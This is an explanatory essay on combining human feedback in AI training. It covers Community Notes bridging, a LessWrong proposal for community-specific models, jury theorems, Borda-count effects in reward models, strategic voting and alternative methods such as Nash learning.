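Two people can vote the same way and still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement that X's formula cannot represent. Notes that barely divide left from right can also divide raters on a second position. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those least divisive on the second position and 11.7% of the most divisive. Fitting two positions would not by itself get more of the divisive notes shown, because their intercepts are low whether the model fits one position or two. Requiring agreement on both positions would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement on either would be looser.

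The evidence is mixed on whether a line learned largely from American politics works well elsewhere. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which raters' positions corresponded to left and right, and partly to hostility towards elites. But it also found that X systematically showed too few notes on polarising posts around elections.

In small language communities, a shortage of raters seems to affect whether notes are shown more than the scoring formula does. X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the median Greek note had only 19 ratings. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the Greek rate at 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment, at 9.3%.

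The adjustment does not help a developer who wants to train a model for Greek readers. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes were in Greek, and they divided raters on the second position more than notes in general did. A reward model trained on the whole collection would have to predict Greek readers' disagreements mostly from other people's.

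## A proposal for models that each community keeps retraining

Greek readers would depend less on other people's ratings if they had their own version of a model and kept correcting it. On 2 January 2026, a biologist who posts on LessWrong as foodforthought suggested giving every community such a version, in *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*. The author calls the post a "raw and unfiltered brain dump" and admits to only a naive grasp of how AI models work, but raises good objections to the idea. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, is relevant to most of them.

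### Two levels of feedback

Users' feedback would continually make small changes to some of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each judgment would become a gradient, a list of small adjustments to those weights that would make the approved behaviour more likely. The company would receive the gradients anonymously and apply each community's gradients to that community's own version of the model. Every version would also receive some feedback from humanity as a whole.

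The author reasons that social feedback keeps individuals in line with their culture and the world's cultures at least roughly compatible. The author's worry is that bad actors will misuse poorly aligned systems, or that such systems will talk well-meaning people into terrible acts, not that a superhuman AI will turn evil. Separate versions are meant to answer whose values a model should have, and humanity's feedback is meant to restrain extremist groups. A religious community's version could endorse observances that outsiders don't share, but it would have difficulty endorsing terrorism or genocide. At the least, it would reflect the fact that most other groups condemn them. The author presents these benefits only as possibilities.

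Weak feedback from humanity may do little to restrain a model that an extremist group retrains. Suppose the model's position on some question runs from 0, the world's average view, to 10, the group's view, and that each source of feedback pulls in proportion to its distance from the model. If humanity's pull is a tenth as strong as the group's, the model settles at 10/1.1, or about 9.1. To hold it at 1, humanity's pull would have to be nine times as strong as the group's, which would also shrink every harmless difference in etiquette or worship by nine tenths. Humanity's feedback would therefore need to be strong on some subjects and weak on others, and someone would have to decide which.

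### Popularity and truth

The post's first objection is that popularity does not make a view right. It says that the mob has not done much better than megalomaniac dictators, and that looking for principles nobody can object to tends to produce weak ones. It still regards community and global norms as the main way people agree on rules they are all willing to follow.

The second objection is that a model rewarded for agreeing with its community could come to treat whatever the community believes as fact, and then press those beliefs on its users. The author wants individuals and fringe groups to be able to use AI to develop unpopular ideas, which is hard if training penalizes disagreement with the majority.

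The objection is probably right that a model trained on a community's votes will repeat the community's myths, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Its other claim, that the model would also learn to defer to the group in general, is more speculative, and the post offers no evidence either way. Researchers could test this by training a model on a community's votes about one set of factual claims, then asking it about unrelated claims that the community gets wrong but has never voted on.

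### Flagging disputes, or relying on a shared core

The proposed remedy is to reward a model for flagging contested claims, acknowledging opposing views and stating them in their strongest form. Later feedback from users would penalise only a failure to do these things, and would not push the model towards either side. The flags should be unobtrusive. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong should be able to reason from that premise without reopening the argument each time, even if 90% of people disagree. The model could just write "given the premise", and point out when a controversial conclusion depends on an unusual assumption.

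This would help with disputes about values. On factual questions, a flag shows how many people disagree but not who is right, so a true statement about knuckles could be labeled "contested" because many people believe a myth. Users' ordinary ratings also can't supply the reward for flagging, because people who like to be endorsed would probably give lower ratings to a chatbot that kept mentioning how rare their views are. Someone else would have to judge which claims need a flag.

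A commenter on the post thought much of this was unnecessary because nearly everyone already shares some core values. The commenter's examples were that human extinction would be very bad, fairness is desirable, incest is generally wrong and flowers are pretty. The commenter argued that an AI aligned to these values, and otherwise honest, law-abiding and helpful, would already be unwilling to kill everyone, and considered that a great start. The author largely agreed, but replied that these are still particular values that exclude others, and that people who ask "whose values?" deserve to be told that.

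The commenter's argument is persuasive about extinction, but it also weakens the case for continual retraining, because a developer can teach a model not to kill everyone without collecting daily votes on it. Feedback would be most useful outside the core, where people disagree. Nearly everyone favours fairness, but they disagree about what is fair, and the author suspects that supposedly universal rules such as "do not steal" have usually protected only members of the tribe.

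### When a majority is likely to be right

Majorities can be much more accurate than their members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. If n people (an odd number) vote independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

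where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the conditions as a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. Online voting often fails to meet the last two, because voters do worse than chance on questions about a common myth and tend to follow earlier votes when they can see them.

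Hiding the votes would not make people independent if they had all read the same thing. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the fact itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Suppose everyone has read the same article, which has an 80% chance of being sound. Readers of a sound article are right 70% of the time, and readers of a misleading one 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 101 voters almost always follows the article, so it is right only about 80% of the time, and adding voters would not raise that figure.

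Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, among people who have read the same misleading article, the votes are independent of one another, but the voters are no longer competent.

In the LessWrong proposal, the model could have the same effect as the article. Suppose members of a large community accept their model's answer some of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, with 60% accuracy. When the model is wrong, members who defer to it half the time are right only 30% of the time, so most members vote for the wrong answer and the next round of training reinforces it. The error survives whenever members defer more than one time in six, because their accuracy then falls below 50%. Collecting some votes before members see the model's answer would help.

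The theorem also assumes that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. There may be no correct option when a community decides whether to observe a fast or allow swearing. A vote can still be a fair way to settle such a question, but a large majority is then no evidence that the chosen option is correct.

### What pooled preferences add up to

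When people want different things, training on their pooled judgments has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points by rank. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and none to their last.

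The proof is short. When training has minimized the loss, each answer's average predicted chance of beating the others equals the share of comparisons it won. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chances against every other answer, so an answer that won a larger share must have a higher score. That share is the Borda count on a different scale. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results.

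Suppose 100 members of a support forum rank three replies. Reply A is blunt, B is gentle, and C is a clumsier version of B.

| Reply | Rank among 60 members | Rank among 40 members | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | First | Last | 120 |
| B (gentle) | Second | First | 140 |
| C (gentle but clumsy) | Last | Second | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 members prefer A to B. B's Bradley-Terry score is 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of members prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If C had not been an option, A's score would have been 0.41 higher than B's.

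RLHF would magnify these small leads, as it can with a small preference for flattery. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, training with C among the options makes B about 21 times as likely as A, while training without C makes A about 58 times as likely as B. Including C reverses the result even though nobody changed their mind about A or B and C was nobody's first choice.

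B is a defensible winner because no one ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority prefers, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. A developer might want that kind of compromise, as X does when it looks for notes that both sides find helpful. But B wins here only because the options include a clumsy copy of it, which it beats in all 100 rankings.

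Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. Language models produce many clones because they often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, so that a group of near-copies has about as much influence as one answer. The correction assumes that people barely distinguish between the copies. In the forum example, everyone prefers B to C, and B would still be ahead if B and C each had half of A's weight.

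Continual retraining could make the problem worse. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Dai and Fleisig, who point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model changes as feedback arrives. Once the forum's model had learned to prefer gentle replies, it would write more of them. Some would be better than others, and the best would gain more points by beating the rest.

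### Minorities and false votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example in which a company asks students to rate a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions. Most of the students have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 point from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant then gains students 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would vote against it.

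The same researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from data showing only which answer people preferred, because a vote does not record how much the voter cares. They add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Separate versions would solve the problem if low-income students had their own, but not if they shared one with their whole school, where they would still be outvoted.

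The researchers also propose detecting such splits by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A version that judged each answer by the bottom of its range made this mistake 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

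A model like this might help with foodforthought's remedy by identifying answers that divide users. Like a bridging score, it would miss an error that all users share.

Under a Borda count, people can also gain by voting insincerely. If 21 of the 60 members who like the blunt reply pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to 119 points and A would win with 120. In the proposed scheme, they would only have to pick the clumsy reply whenever they saw it beside the gentle one. Anonymous feedback would make such a campaign hard to spot, especially if some people had several accounts.

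### Choosing the rule openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* stresses that no method of training on preferences is neutral, because each one implies some rule for collective decisions. Developers can change the rule without noticing. Some reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the forum example, A beats both of the others, so this step changes the winner to A.

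Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's feedback. In their example, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. No rule is perfect, because Arrow's theorem, proved in the 1950s, shows that any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must make one voter a dictator.

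One proposal would add an explicit step to RLHF in which several people rank the answers to each prompt, a published rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. Alternatively, the developer could predict different people's ratings separately, as in the proposal for Community Notes, and combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. This version would suit online communities, where the people who vote are seldom typical of the members.

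An explicit rule also lets developers consider how easily people could manipulate it. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages ratings, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by entering a 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 either way. The median works in this simple setting, but Conitzer and colleagues note that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes benefit from voting insincerely.

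A reward model may not follow the rule chosen for it, even if the rule is good. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. These models calculate scores from a fixed set of features, and the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get a unanimous one wrong.

Researchers have since developed methods that do not rely on a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time in direct comparisons with those of any other policy. In the forum example, it would choose A. If majorities prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, it gives each of the three some of the time. In a standard model of noisy voters, its worst-case loss of average benefit is about as small as any method can achieve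 from one comparison per person. That loss is at most about half the worst case for ordinary reward learning.

Asking each person for a second comparison may be more useful still. If a crowd splits evenly between two answers, one comparison per person cannot show whether people are indifferent or divided into two camps with strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each is. A developer could then protect a minority without knowing in advance who belongs to it. The LessWrong proposal would lose this information if the company merged anonymous gradients without tracking which judgments came from the same person.

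In the talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield makes a more basic criticism, objecting to treating alignment as collecting and combining individual preferences. Human groups cooperate through shared rules, such as the rule that someone who eats the food others bring back to camp should also contribute. The proposal is closer to this kind of cooperation than ordinary RLHF is, since it is about communities and their norms. But members of a real community can argue about a rule, ask for an exception or agree to change it. They can't do any of these things through ratings alone, and they may not know which rule their model has learned.

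Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving different groups their own AI systems. They compare this to diners who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. But a split can divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions, such as a national government, need one system for everybody. Unlike diners at separate restaurants, AI systems trained for rival communities may also have to interact, and could come into conflict.
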